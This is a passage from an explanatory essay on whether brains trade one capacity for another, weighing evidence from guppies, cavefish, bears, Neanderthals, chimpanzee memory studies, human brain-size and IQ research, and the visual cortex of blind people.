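The best-known proposal for such a trade-off is *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (1995), by the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler. People don't burn much more energy at rest than other mammals of their size, despite their large brains, so Aiello and Wheeler looked for an organ that had shrunk. They calculated that a 65 kg human has a brain about 850 g heavier than a typical primate of that weight would have, and a gut about 780 g lighter. The two tissues use similar amounts of energy per gram, so the smaller gut saves almost exactly as much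 energy as the extra brain tissue uses. A smaller gut needs food that is easier to digest, which would connect the growth of the brain to a better diet.

If this were a general rule, mammals with large brains for their size should have small guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler tested this in 2011 using organ weights from 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After controlling for fat-free body mass, they found no negative correlation between brain size and the size of the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy. Species with larger brains did tend to carry less fat. The researchers suggested that large brains and body fat both protect against starvation, since an animal can survive a food shortage by using its intelligence to find food or by living off its reserves.

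Their result is strong evidence against a general trade-off between gut and brain size in mammals. It doesn't rule one out in the human lineage, because a single species may differ from most. Many mammals may also have supported larger brains by using more energy overall instead of shrinking another organ, since those that burn more energy for their weight tend to have larger brains. Fish may be more constrained. In 2015, Tsuboi and colleagues found that Lake Tanganyika cichlids with larger brains tended to have smaller guts.

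### Breeding guppies for bigger brains

Comparisons between species can't easily separate the effects of a large brain from those of other differences. Kotrschal and colleagues avoided this problem in 2013 by selectively breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations, the two groups' brains differed by about 9%. The large-brained females were better at learning to use the number of symbols on a card to find food, but the large-brained males showed no such advantage.

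Among the fish bred for larger brains, males had guts that were 20% smaller and females had guts that were 8% smaller. The large-brained fish also had 19% fewer offspring in their first brood. This is better evidence of a trade-off than a correlation would be, since the researchers selected only for brain size and the other differences followed. But it doesn't prove that energy was the cause, because the same genes might affect the growth of both the brain and the gut. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe also questioned how much a single numerical task shows about cognition.

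A later count found that the large-brained guppies had more neurons, roughly in proportion to their larger brains, so the learning result supports the size view within one species. The same research group also selected guppies for a large forebrain relative to the rest of the brain, and these fish did better on a test of self-control, which favours the allocation view. Both kinds of change seem able to improve performance in guppies. The large-brained fish in the first experiment also had fewer offspring, a serious disadvantage that may explain why wild guppies don't all have larger brains.

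### Fish that lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra comes close to the worked example in which vision becomes worthless. Some populations live in rivers and can see, while others have lost their eyes after living for a long time in dark caves. Moran, Softley and Warrant measured the oxygen use of the tetra's eyes and brain in 2015. They calculated that vision, including the part of the brain that processes it, takes 15% of a 1 g fish's resting energy. In an 8.5 g fish it takes 5%, because the eyes and brain make up a smaller share of a larger body.

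A blind cavefish thus saves a substantial amount of energy, particularly when young, in a place with little food. Its other senses make up for some of the lost sight. Cavefish have more taste buds than their river relatives and a more sensitive system for detecting movements in the water. But the gain in taste may have helped cause the loss of sight, rather than being a reallocation of the energy saved. A developmental signal that enlarges the jaws and increases the number of taste buds also makes the embryonic eyes degenerate.

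Cavefish are good evidence that vision uses a lot of energy and that evolution will remove it when it is useless. But nobody seems to have shown that they have become better general learners, so they are not good evidence that losing vision makes a brain more intelligent. For a hungry animal, a simpler benefit of saving energy is needing less food.

### Why does a bear have so few cortical neurons?

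The body may compete with the brain for energy in the brown bear, whose cortex has only about as many neurons as a cat's. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons* proposes that large carnivorans can't get enough energy to sustain many cortical neurons, because hunting takes a lot of energy and often fails, while the brain needs fuel all the time. The evidence is thin because the study examined only one lion, one hyena and one bear, and brown bears eat many plants.

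The size of the bear's cerebellum is also hard to reconcile with a shortage of energy as the reason it has so few cortical neurons. The bear has 9.3 billion cerebellar neurons, compared with 1.7 billion in a dog. If a cortical neuron uses nearly twenty times as much energy as a cerebellar one in carnivorans, as it does in rodents and primates, the bear's 7.6 billion extra cerebellar neurons use about as much energy as 380 million cortical neurons would. The bear has only about 277 million fewer cortical neurons than the dog. On this rough calculation, a smaller cerebellum would have freed enough energy for the bear to have as many cortical neurons as the dog. A shortage of energy may help to explain why the bear's brain isn't larger, but not why so few of its neurons are in the cortex.

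### The cost of wiring

Even with unlimited food, an animal would face physical limits on its brain, one of which is the volume of the wiring. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that across 59 mammal species, the volume of the cortex's white matter grows as the volume of its grey matter to the power 1.23. A cortex with more grey matter needs more long fibres, and each must be longer. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* likewise found that white matter outgrows grey matter across 14 primate species.

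White matter takes up 44% of the volume of the human cortex. If the cortex followed the power law relating white to grey matter across mammals, doubling its grey matter would raise that share to about 48%, and increasing it tenfold would raise it to 57%. So wiring would take up a slowly growing share of the space as the cortex grew, but it wouldn't bring growth to a sudden stop.

The increase would be much faster if large brains kept all their parts closely connected. Two neurons in the same 1 mm wide column of cortex have about a 1 in 100 chance of being directly connected, compared with about 1 in a million for two distant neurons. Primate brains save space by keeping most connections local, but their regions then share less of what they compute.

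Distance also causes delay. Signals between the two halves of the human brain take from a few milliseconds in thick motor fibres to more than 15 in thin prefrontal ones, according to figures cited in *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026). Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. At that rate, halving the delay would take a fibre four times as wide, which would use four times the energy and fill sixteen times the volume. In fibres insulated with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, so halving the delay takes a fibre twice as wide, which still fills four times the volume.

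Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but they also push neurons apart, so the signals have farther to travel. Fibres and dendrites fill about 60% of the volume of grey matter. Laughlin and Sejnowski describe a calculation in which this proportion keeps local delays shortest.

### Small neurons or large ones

Neuron size involves a similar compromise. A large neuron has room for more synapses and longer fibres, so it can connect with more of a growing brain, but large neurons cannot be packed as closely or pass signals as quickly as the small neurons of primates and birds.

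Neurons can't keep shrinking, because a thin fibre has few ion channels. When there are too few, one channel opening by chance can set off an accidental spike. Laughlin and Sejnowski put the minimum width at about 0.1 micrometres, a third of the average in the cortex. Scientific American reports a somewhat higher limit, 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, and adds that the thinnest fibres in the brain probably already produce about six accidental spikes a second, while slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

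The long connections in large brains also limit their activity. A spike uses over three times as much energy in a human cortex as in a rat's, yet each gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose. Lennie concludes that far fewer human neurons can be active at once. Adding neurons therefore increases what a brain can store and represent more than it increases how many signals the brain can send at once.

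Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that these pressures set a ceiling. White matter makes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35% in humans, and he predicts that it would fill about half of a 3,000 cubic centimetre primate brain. He estimates that processing power peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the human size, and that further growth makes a brain less efficient. The exact figure is doubtful because he reached it by extending trends in living primates far beyond the largest primate brain measured. Elephants and sperm whales have brains larger than 3,500 cubic centimetres, so if there is a ceiling, it limits what a larger brain can do, not how large it can grow.

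## Did the human brain grow, or was it divided up differently?

The human brain is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses a lot of energy. If our ancestors needed to plan better, enlarging only the tissue used for planning would have required less energy than enlarging the whole brain. Biologists call this selective growth mosaic evolution. But shared developmental processes build all parts of the brain, so the parts may have had to grow together, which biologists call concerted evolution.

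### Growing together or separately

In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared the sizes of brain parts across mammals and argued that the parts grow together. They found that the parts that develop latest grow the most as brains get larger, a pattern called "late equals large". Willemet (2020), in *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution*, explains that they thought the timing of development caused this pattern. If they were right, selection for a better cortex would enlarge the whole brain, with each part growing by a predictable amount.

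This could happen through cell division. The cells that produce neurons can double in number with each round of division, so parts of the brain that go through more rounds gain more when development takes longer. Suppose these cells divide for 10 rounds in an early part of the brain and 15 rounds in a late part. If development takes a fifth longer throughout, the early part gains 2 rounds and becomes 4 times as large, while the late part gains 3 rounds and becomes 8 times as large. The table starts with 5 g of each part and lengthens development twice.

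| Timetable | Early part | Late part | Whole brain | Late part's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 g | 5 g | 10 g | 50% |
| One-fifth longer | 20 g | 40 g | 60 g | 67% |
| Two-fifths longer | 80 g | 320 g | 400 g | 80% |

When the early part's mass grows fourfold, the late part's grows eightfold, so the late part's mass rises as the early part's mass to the power 1.5 (4^1.5 = 8). The late part's share of the brain rises from half to two-thirds, although only the timetable for the whole brain changed. So a part's growing share doesn't show that evolution singled it out. Showing that requires a part larger than expected for a brain of that size. If the late part of the 60 g brain weighed 50 g instead of 40 g, a longer timetable couldn't explain the extra 10 g.

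In 2000 Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued that brain parts do change separately. They found that parts with close working connections had evolved together, even after allowing for changes in the rest of the brain. *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* reports that both pairs of researchers used the same measurements of mammals, so they disagreed about what the data meant.

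The data can support both answers because even a very close fit leaves room for differences. *Toward the quantification of cognition* (Granger, 2020) reports that equations based on brain size explain more than 99% of the variation in the size of brain areas among great apes and humans, and calls the departures from such equations "surprisingly minute". But if the size of a brain part typically differs from the mammalian average by a factor of ten, then even with a 99% fit the part is typically about a quarter larger or a fifth smaller than predicted, a difference that could matter a lot to the animal.

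Some parts of the brain clearly can change separately. The primate olfactory system, which handles smell, doesn't follow the usual mammalian pattern, and researchers have bred guppies with a larger forebrain relative to the rest of the brain. A computer simulation in *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration* suggests when brain parts are likely to evolve together and when they are likely to evolve separately. Joint growth did well when conditions varied a lot, because it quickly produced a brain that was roughly right. Separate change was slower but more accurate, and did better in stable conditions or when brain size was tightly limited.

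If the parts of the human brain mostly grew together, growth has to explain the abilities that other apes lack. Rodriguez and Granger (2016), in *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity*, suggest how it might have produced grammar. To understand "the rat the cat chased escaped", a listener has to keep the rat in mind, deal with the cat and then return to the rat. Computer scientists use the term "stack" for a memory that returns the latest item first. Rodriguez and Granger conjecture that the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, works like a stack, and that a cortex that is large relative to the hippocampus can use it repeatedly to nest one phrase inside another. Nobody has shown that the hippocampus works this way. If it does, growth could produce a new kind of ability, because the cortex automatically becomes larger relative to the hippocampus as the brain grows.

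### How large is the human prefrontal cortex?

The prefrontal cortex is the part of the brain that people most often think grew disproportionately in human evolution. In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it makes up 29% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus macaques.

Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, counted neurons and found that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. If so, humans have more prefrontal neurons simply because they have more cortical neurons. At 8%, a human with 16 billion cortical neurons would have about 1.3 billion prefrontal neurons, and a chimpanzee with 7.4 billion would have about 0.6 billion.

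Using brain scans, Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) found in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* that the prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter is up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques, and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. For the white matter underneath, the figures were 2.4 and 1.7.

Much of the disagreement comes from where researchers draw the boundary of the prefrontal cortex. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory, which made the neuron counts, defines it as all the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In the hemisphere that Ribeiro and colleagues studied, this was the first 17 of 101 slices, each 2 mm thick. Researchers can apply this rule in the same way to any primate, but Donahue and colleagues found that it misses prefrontal cortex further back,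 especially in humans, so it could hide a real human increase.

A broader definition gives a much larger number. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the frontal lobe holds 34% of cortical neurons and that 85% of these are prefrontal, or 29% of the cortical total. This count includes areas that help prepare movements, which many researchers would leave out. Depending on the definition, a human has either 1.3 billion or 4.6 billion prefrontal neurons. A comparison between species is useful only if it applies the same definition to all of them, and a simple line across the brain may not mark the same areas in each.

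How large the prefrontal cortex seems also depends on which areas it is compared with. *The prefrontal cortex*, a 2023 review, describes an analysis that found it unusually large in great apes, and largest in humans, relative to the primary visual cortex and the motor areas of the frontal lobe. But sensory and motor areas change relatively little in primate evolution, so almost any association area would look large beside them. According to *A Brain for Speech*, recent evidence suggests that the prefrontal cortex grew along with the association areas further back in the brain. Evolution may therefore have favoured association cortex in general.

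The scans also showed a bigger difference in white matter than in grey matter, which suggests that the human prefrontal cortex gained connections as well as cells. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a larger fraction of neurons in the prefrontal cortex sends fibres into the white matter than anywhere else in the human cortex. But they studied only one person, so their result can't show whether this is special to humans.

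Even if Donahue and colleagues are right about the grey matter, growth explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Humans have about 2.2 times as many cortical neurons. If the prefrontal share of those neurons is also 1.2 times as large, humans have about 2.6 times as many prefrontal neurons, rather than 2.2 times. Growth may also have caused some of the increase in share, as in the example of the longer timetable.

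### Vision's falling share

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that V1 is about the same size in humans and chimpanzees, as are the primary areas for movement and touch. Broca's area, which is important for speech, is six times as large in humans. If V1 stayed the same size while the brain became 3.75 times as large, its share of the brain would fall to just over a quarter of what it was. This would be a big change in allocation even though V1 lost no tissue.

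The primary visual cortex (V1) generally takes up a smaller share of larger primate brains, so growth in both V1 and the rest of the brain can explain some of the fall in V1's share, but may not explain all of it. *The Effects of Latitude on Hominin Social Network Maintenance* (Pearce, 2013) cites evidence that human V1 is smaller than expected even for a primate with a brain our size.

V1 is also only the beginning of the visual system. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) report that a macaque's V1 is 51% as large as a human's, but its later visual areas are 14% as large as ours. These later areas also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers, so it is hard to say how much of their growth was for vision and how much for thought.

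Barton and Barrett add that primates with relatively more "non-visual" cortex also tend to have more input from the eyes and a larger V1. If vision and thought mainly competed for tissue, we would expect the opposite.

Fossils could show whether the allocation changed before the brain grew. In 1925 Raymond Dart described the Taung child, a young *Australopithecus africanus* whose skull had left a natural cast of its brain's surface. He argued that the brain, though still small, was already organised differently from an ape's. According to *What can volumes reveal about human brain evolution?*, the evidence comes from the position of the lunate sulcus, a groove that marks the front edge of V1 in apes. If V1 had already shrunk in such a small brain, growth couldn't have been the cause. But researchers have long disagreed about where the groove lies on these casts.

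### Did large eyes leave Neanderthals less brain for social life?

Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans who lived at the same time. Pearce, Stringer and Dunbar (2013), in *New insights into differences in brain organization*, argued that the two groups used their brains differently. Neanderthals evolved in Europe, where there is less light than in Africa, and had larger eye sockets than modern humans. In living primates, larger eye sockets go with larger eyes and more visual cortex. Neanderthals were also more heavily built. If seeing and controlling the body took up more of a brain of the same size, less was left for other tasks, such as keeping track of friends and allies.

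The main comparison in Pearce's thesis used 13 Neanderthals and 32 modern humans from 27,000 to 75,000 years ago, with brain size measured as the volume inside the skull. She estimated the visual cortex from the height of the eye socket, which averaged 36.4 mm in 12 Neanderthals and 30.6 mm in 15 modern humans across all periods. She converted this height into an area of visual cortex using an equation based on five primate species, multiplied the area by a thickness of 2 mm, and added an estimate for white matter. The resulting averages were 202 cubic centimetres for Neanderthals and 92 for modern humans. She then subtracted the Neanderthals' excess from their brain volumes, and separately adjusted both groups for body mass.

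| Average brain volume (cm³) | Neanderthals | Modern humans | Neanderthals smaller by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1,473 | 1,474 | 0% |
| Adjusted for vision | 1,342 | 1,474 | 9% |
| Adjusted for body mass | 1,254 | 1,332 | 6% |
| Adjusted for both | 1,130 | 1,332 | 15% |

Pearce converted these volumes into group sizes with a line fitted to 25 species of monkeys and apes. The unadjusted volumes gave social networks of 177 people for both groups, while the adjusted ones gave 144 for Neanderthals and 164 for modern humans. A second method gave a wider gap, 107 against 152. In the Royal Society's *Neanderthal brains focussed on vision and movement* (2013), the researchers suggested that Neanderthals, having fewer friends, would have had less help in hard times and more trouble preserving innovations, which might help explain why they died out. Pearce also points out that Neanderthals moved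 stone over shorter distances than modern humans, as we might expect if their networks were smaller.

The weakest step is the estimate of the visual cortex. In Pearce's equation, the area of visual cortex rises as the size of the eye socket to the power 4.33. Neanderthal eye sockets were 19% taller, and 1.19^4.33 is about 2.1, so the equation gives them more than twice as much visual cortex. But their eye sockets were only 5% wider, and using width would give them only about 26% more. The equation was fitted to widths, in species with round eye sockets, and human ones aren't round. Using width wouldn't solve the problem, because both groups would then have impossibly large estimates for visual cortex.

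Pearce checked the equation against scans of 99 living people, whose visual cortex averaged about 60 cubic centimetres. She considered this reasonably close to her estimate of 92 for fossil modern humans, although it is a third lower. If the equation overestimates Neanderthal visual cortex by the same proportion, their excess also shrinks by a third.

Adjusting for body mass adds little support. That adjustment alone produced a difference small enough to be due to chance, and it relies on Jerison's doubtful assumption that a heavier body needs more brain to run it.

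Other anthropologists questioned the evidence from eye sockets. Trenton Holliday told Hughes (2013, *From Neanderthal Skull to Neanderthal Brain?*) that Neanderthals had larger faces and that the difference in visual areas would probably disappear after correcting for face size. Pearce replied that a larger eye socket, whatever its cause, still means a larger eye and a larger visual cortex. In her thesis, she compared the eye sockets with the face, and the result depended on which measurements she used.

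In 2015 Traynor and colleagues tested whether eye-socket size predicts group size in 18 living primate species active by day. Eye-socket size explained 29% of the variation in group size, but species with larger eye sockets tended to live in larger groups, not smaller ones. Once the researchers accounted for the neocortex ratio, eye-socket size added nothing to the prediction. They concluded that the size of Neanderthals' groups cannot be inferred from their eye sockets. Dunbar, Pearce and Stringer replied in *Response to: Traynor et al.* (2016) that the critique contained errors and misconceptions.

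The original argument compared two kinds of human with brains of equal size, so the critique doesn't quite test it. Across primates, larger eyes could go with larger groups because both go with larger brains. But if visual cortex leaves less tissue for social thought, species with larger eyes should have smaller groups than their neocortex predicts. Traynor and colleagues found no sign of this, though eighteen species are too few to rule out a small effect.

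Some evidence suggests that Neanderthals' visual areas differed from those of modern humans. *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain* reports that living people with more Neanderthal-derived variants tend to have more Neanderthal-like skulls, along with differences in the visual cortex and in a groove in the parietal lobe. Pearce also cites a gene variant associated with a relatively larger occipital cortex, which includes V1, and a relatively smaller region of the left temporal lobe. So some trade-offs between visual and other areas may exist among living people. Neither finding shows that Neanderthals were worse at managing relationships.

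In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) asked how much such differences would matter. Earlier researchers had estimated the sizes of Neanderthal brain regions by digitally fitting a modern brain to the shape of fossil skulls. Schoenemann and colleagues used the same technique to compare living people from the United States and China. These two groups differed more than Neanderthals and early modern humans had in 9 of the 13 regions. Based on the weak link between brain anatomy and test performance, they predicted a cognitive difference between Neanderthals and modern humans of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about 2 points on an IQ scale.

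This is good evidence against inferring a large difference in intelligence from skull shape. The figure of 0.14 is less secure, because it applies a relationship found among living people to a comparison between two kinds of human. Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the earlier estimates, told Scientific American (*Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*) that even a small average difference could matter over many generations. He may be right, but then it would be very hard to tell from fossils whether brain allocation contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

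### Did humans give up visual memory for language?

The primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa has proposed another trade-off, between memory and language. He thinks the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could remember a whole scene in detail after a brief glance, and that our ancestors lost much of this ability as they gained language, because a brain has limited capacity. A chimpanzee benefits from seeing at once where the ripe fruit or the rivals are, but a human can benefit more from naming what is there and telling others.

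His main evidence comes from experiments with chimpanzees that had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. In 2007 he and Sana Inoue showed them numerals scattered across a touchscreen, then covered each one with a white square. The chimpanzees had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. A young male called Ayumu got about 80% of trials right with five numerals, even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time to look from one to the next. University students did about as well as Ayumu when they had 650 milliseconds, but at 210 milliseconds they got only about 40% right.

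But Ayumu had practised extensively, and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported a similar result with trained students in 2010. Two people are enough to show that humans can reach this level, but not how many could or how quickly they would learn compared with chimpanzees. Ayumu wasn't typical of chimpanzees either, since the young ones did better than their mothers.

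The task also measures more than memory. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* describes a later experiment in which the chimpanzees made more mistakes as the number of numerals increased, even when the numerals stayed visible. Some of their errors therefore came from difficulty with the order itself. Differences in how well people and chimpanzees have learned the sequence, or in how fast they respond, could affect a comparison of their memories.

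Matsuzawa could reply that trained people reach the same score in a different way, perhaps by grouping the numerals into a pattern, and that chimpanzees still have the better immediate memory, but nobody has shown this. Even if chimpanzees had an advantage, it wouldn't follow that language had taken over tissue that humans once used for visual memory. Human brains gained a great deal of tissue after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, so the larger areas that support speech could have come from that growth.

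## Among people, do a larger brain or a lost sense leave more capacity for thought?

Researchers can scan and test the intelligence of thousands of living people, which they can't do with Neanderthals. These people share the same basic brain plan and can follow the same instructions. If total brain size matters, those with larger brains should score higher. People who have never been able to see might also have more brain left for thought, if freeing tissue from other uses matters.

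### How strong is the link with brain volume?

Brain size varies a lot among healthy adults. According to Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?*, the novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed 2,021 g, while that of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, weighed 1,017 g. On average, though, people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests.

The largest review of the evidence, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), combined 194 independent samples, with more than 26,000 people in all. It found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. The largest single study, *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019), found a slightly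 stronger link among volunteers aged 44 to 81 from a British health project.

| Estimate | People | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meta-analysis (2005) | 1,530 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Second meta-analysis (2015) | 6,778 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Reanalysis, healthy adults only (2017) | 1,758 | 0.31 | 10% |
| UK Biobank (2019) | 18,426 | 0.28 | 8% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 6% |

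The first brain-scan study of healthy men reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and intelligence, but early studies of a question often exaggerate the effect. The meta-analyses also differ because they include different samples and correct for different things. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore ran the analysis under many combinations of these choices. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters of the reasonable combinations gave 0.26 or less.

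The quality of the intelligence test also affects the correlation. Researchers who used a single two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank found correlations of 0.18 and 0.19. Cox and colleagues got 0.28 by extracting the factor that four tests share, which removes much of the measurement error. The 2017 reanalysis estimated the true figure for excellent tests at about 0.40, but it included far fewer people.

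A correlation of 0.24 means that someone whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly 90 to 100 cubic centimetres) larger than average should score about 3.6 IQ points above average. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58% of the time.

### Does a larger brain cause higher scores?

Families differ in diet, health and schooling, any of which could affect both brain size and test scores. Mate choice could also link the two. If intelligent people tended to have children with large-headed people, their descendants would inherit both traits together even if neither affected the other. Comparing siblings deals with both problems, because siblings grow up in the same family and each inherits a random half of each parent's genes.

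Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found that the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher. The correlation within families was 0.18 among 1,022 people with brain scans, and 0.19 in a sample of 2,698 people that used head circumference as a proxy for brain size. Some earlier studies found no such tendency, but each had fewer than 100 people, too few to reliably detect a link this weak. Something that affects only one sibling, such as an illness in infancy, could still produce a correlation within families.

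Genes offer another way to test whether brain size affects intelligence. If it does, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise test scores. Variants that raise scores need not enlarge the brain, because they may work in other ways, such as altering how synapses change during learning. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction, while only 151 of the 243 most strongly linked to intelligence affected brain volume in the same direction. But the pattern weakened when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris suggest that volume may be a proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in critical regions.

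Other genetic studies find effects in both directions. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, which used data from 37,864 people, found that higher ability also leads to a larger brain, possibly because abler people stay longer in education or look after their health better. These studies treat genetic variants as a natural experiment and must assume that a variant linked to brain size affects test scores only through brain size. That assumption is doubtful because *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* found 92 genes associated with both brain volume and intelligence, mainly ones that help regulate cell growth. A gene of that kind could enlarge the brain and separately change how its neurons connect, and the effect of those connections on test scores would then be mistaken for an effect of brain size.

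Together, the sibling and genetic results make it likely that something about a larger brain raises scores a little, though it may not be the size itself.

### Why don't men score higher than women?

Men have larger brains than women on average. *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain* (Ritchie, Cox and colleagues, 2018) found that men's brains averaged 1,234 cubic centimetres and women's 1,116 among 5,216 people in UK Biobank, a gap of 1.41 standard deviations. If brain volume affected IQ differences between the sexes as much as it seems to affect those among people in general, men would average about 5 IQ points more than women.

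Neither a larger brain nor a lost sense leaves more capacity for thought. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that the sex difference in average intelligence is very small or absent. Scores on separate abilities are more informative than total IQ, because test designers have traditionally balanced their questions so that neither sex has an overall advantage. *The Impasse on Gender Differences in Intelligence* (Giofrè, Allen and colleagues, 2022) combined 79 studies of 46,605 children. Boys did better on visual tasks and on vocabulary and general knowledge, girls were faster at simple processing, and the difference in reasoning about new problems was negligible.

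Body size is probably part of the explanation. Adjusting for height cut the gap in brain volume to 0.42 standard deviations, which would predict a difference of only 1.5 IQ points. But body size may not explain everything, since *Sex Differences in Human Brain Structure at Birth* found that newborn boys' brains were 6% larger than girls' even after adjusting for birth weight.

It is also unclear why brain tissue that comes with a taller body should add less to intelligence. The extra tissue may consist of larger cells, but men, who are taller on average, also seem to have more neurons than women. Scientific American's article gives rough estimates of 23 billion neurons in the neocortex for men and 19 billion for women. The difference of 4 billion is more than three times the number in a raven's entire forebrain. If neuron number had the same effect between the sexes as Herculano-Houzel thinks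 it has between species, the sexes should differ clearly in test scores.

Women have a thicker cortex than men across most of the brain, and many researchers think such differences in structure and connections compensate for smaller size. This is plausible, but nobody has shown which features compensate. There is also some evidence against it. Men in UK Biobank scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the two-minute reasoning test, and brain volume could statistically account for most of this gap. However, sex and brain volume are so closely related that this kind of analysis can hardly separate their effects.

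### Do shares and wiring matter?

The allocation view predicts that, among people with equally large brains, those with more association cortex and less sensory cortex should score higher. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 11,289 people. Total cortical surface area explained 2.7% of the variation in reasoning scores. At a given total area, scores were slightly higher in people with relatively more cortex in part of the prefrontal region and in the upper temporal region, and slightly lower in people with relatively more at the back of the brain, where the visual areas are.

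The allocation view predicts this, but the effect is tiny. People whose visual region was one standard deviation larger than expected scored on average 0.08 points lower on a 13-question test, equivalent to about 0.6 IQ points. Chou and colleagues also used genetic variants to argue that a larger prefrontal area causes higher intelligence, but that result missed the threshold they had set to allow for testing many regions. Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, mapped the cortex of 38,379 people and likewise found only weak associations with intelligence at every point, so no single region seems to account for most of the difference between people.

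Wiring seems to matter separately from size. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, reconstructed the main connections in 38,824 brains. People with more reconstructed connections scored higher on general cognitive function, but largely because they had larger brains. The average association for a brain region fell from 0.10 to 0.03 after a correction for volume. People whose fibres were more consistently aligned also scored higher, and this alignment was almost unrelated to brain volume.

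These associations with wiring were stronger in older people. Similarly, Cox and colleagues found that several measures of grey and white matter together explained 5.4% of the variation in intelligence in middle age and 13.6% in older people. Brain scans in these samples therefore probably partly reflect how well a brain has aged, rather than how much capacity it had to begin with.

In samples of 259 and 498 people, those who did better on reasoning tests tended to have sparser, less branched neurites, the projections of nerve cells, in the cortex. Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018) reported this in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, which estimated neurite density using a scan that tracks the movement of water. They suggested that intelligent brains work efficiently with fewer connections, perhaps because development has pruned the less useful ones.

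Microscope evidence seems to point the other way. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* examined tissue that surgeons had removed from patients' temporal lobes, and found that patients with higher IQs had neurons with larger and more complex dendrites. Both findings could be true, because the scan averages over everything in a small block of tissue, while the microscope study looked at one kind of cell in one region. But the scan doesn't detect branches directly, and its estimates depend on a simplified model of how water moves through tissue.

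### Counting neurons in mice

Neuron counts from five elderly women suggest that brain volume poorly predicts how many neurons a person has. Nobody can count the neurons of a living person, so the most direct test of whether individuals with more neurons are more intelligent comes from animals.

Neves and colleagues tested mice on learning, movement and smell, then counted the neurons in each part of their brains (*Lack of correlation between number of neurons and behavioral performance in Swiss mice*). Some mice had twice as many neurons as others, but the number in the cortex, the hippocampus or any other region had no detectable relation to how well the mice did. The result supports a warning by Herculano-Houzel, one of the researchers, against applying a rule about species to individuals.

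The result doesn't rule out a link as weak as the human one. An experiment needs about 134 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, more than most behavioural studies of mice use. A mouse's score may also depend on how frightened it is. In the guppy breeding experiments, fish from the large-brained lines had more neurons, and the females learned better. But selective breeding may have changed more than neuron number, so the two results don't directly conflict.

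### What does the visual cortex do in blind people?

Blindness seems to offer a natural test of reallocation. The forum post *Are big brains for processing sensory input?* argues that large animals need large brains to handle more sensory data and that humans might be able to trade some of their detailed senses for general cognitive power. A commenter asked whether blind people are more intelligent.

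The visual cortex remains active in people born blind. In 1996 Sadato and colleagues found that it became active when blind people read Braille with their fingers. Other researchers have found that it responds when blind people locate sounds. In 2011 Bedny and colleagues reported that parts of it were more active when people born blind listened to sentences than when they listened to lists of unconnected words, much as the usual language areas are. A later study from the same laboratory found that activity in part of the visual cortex rose as blind people solved harder equations.

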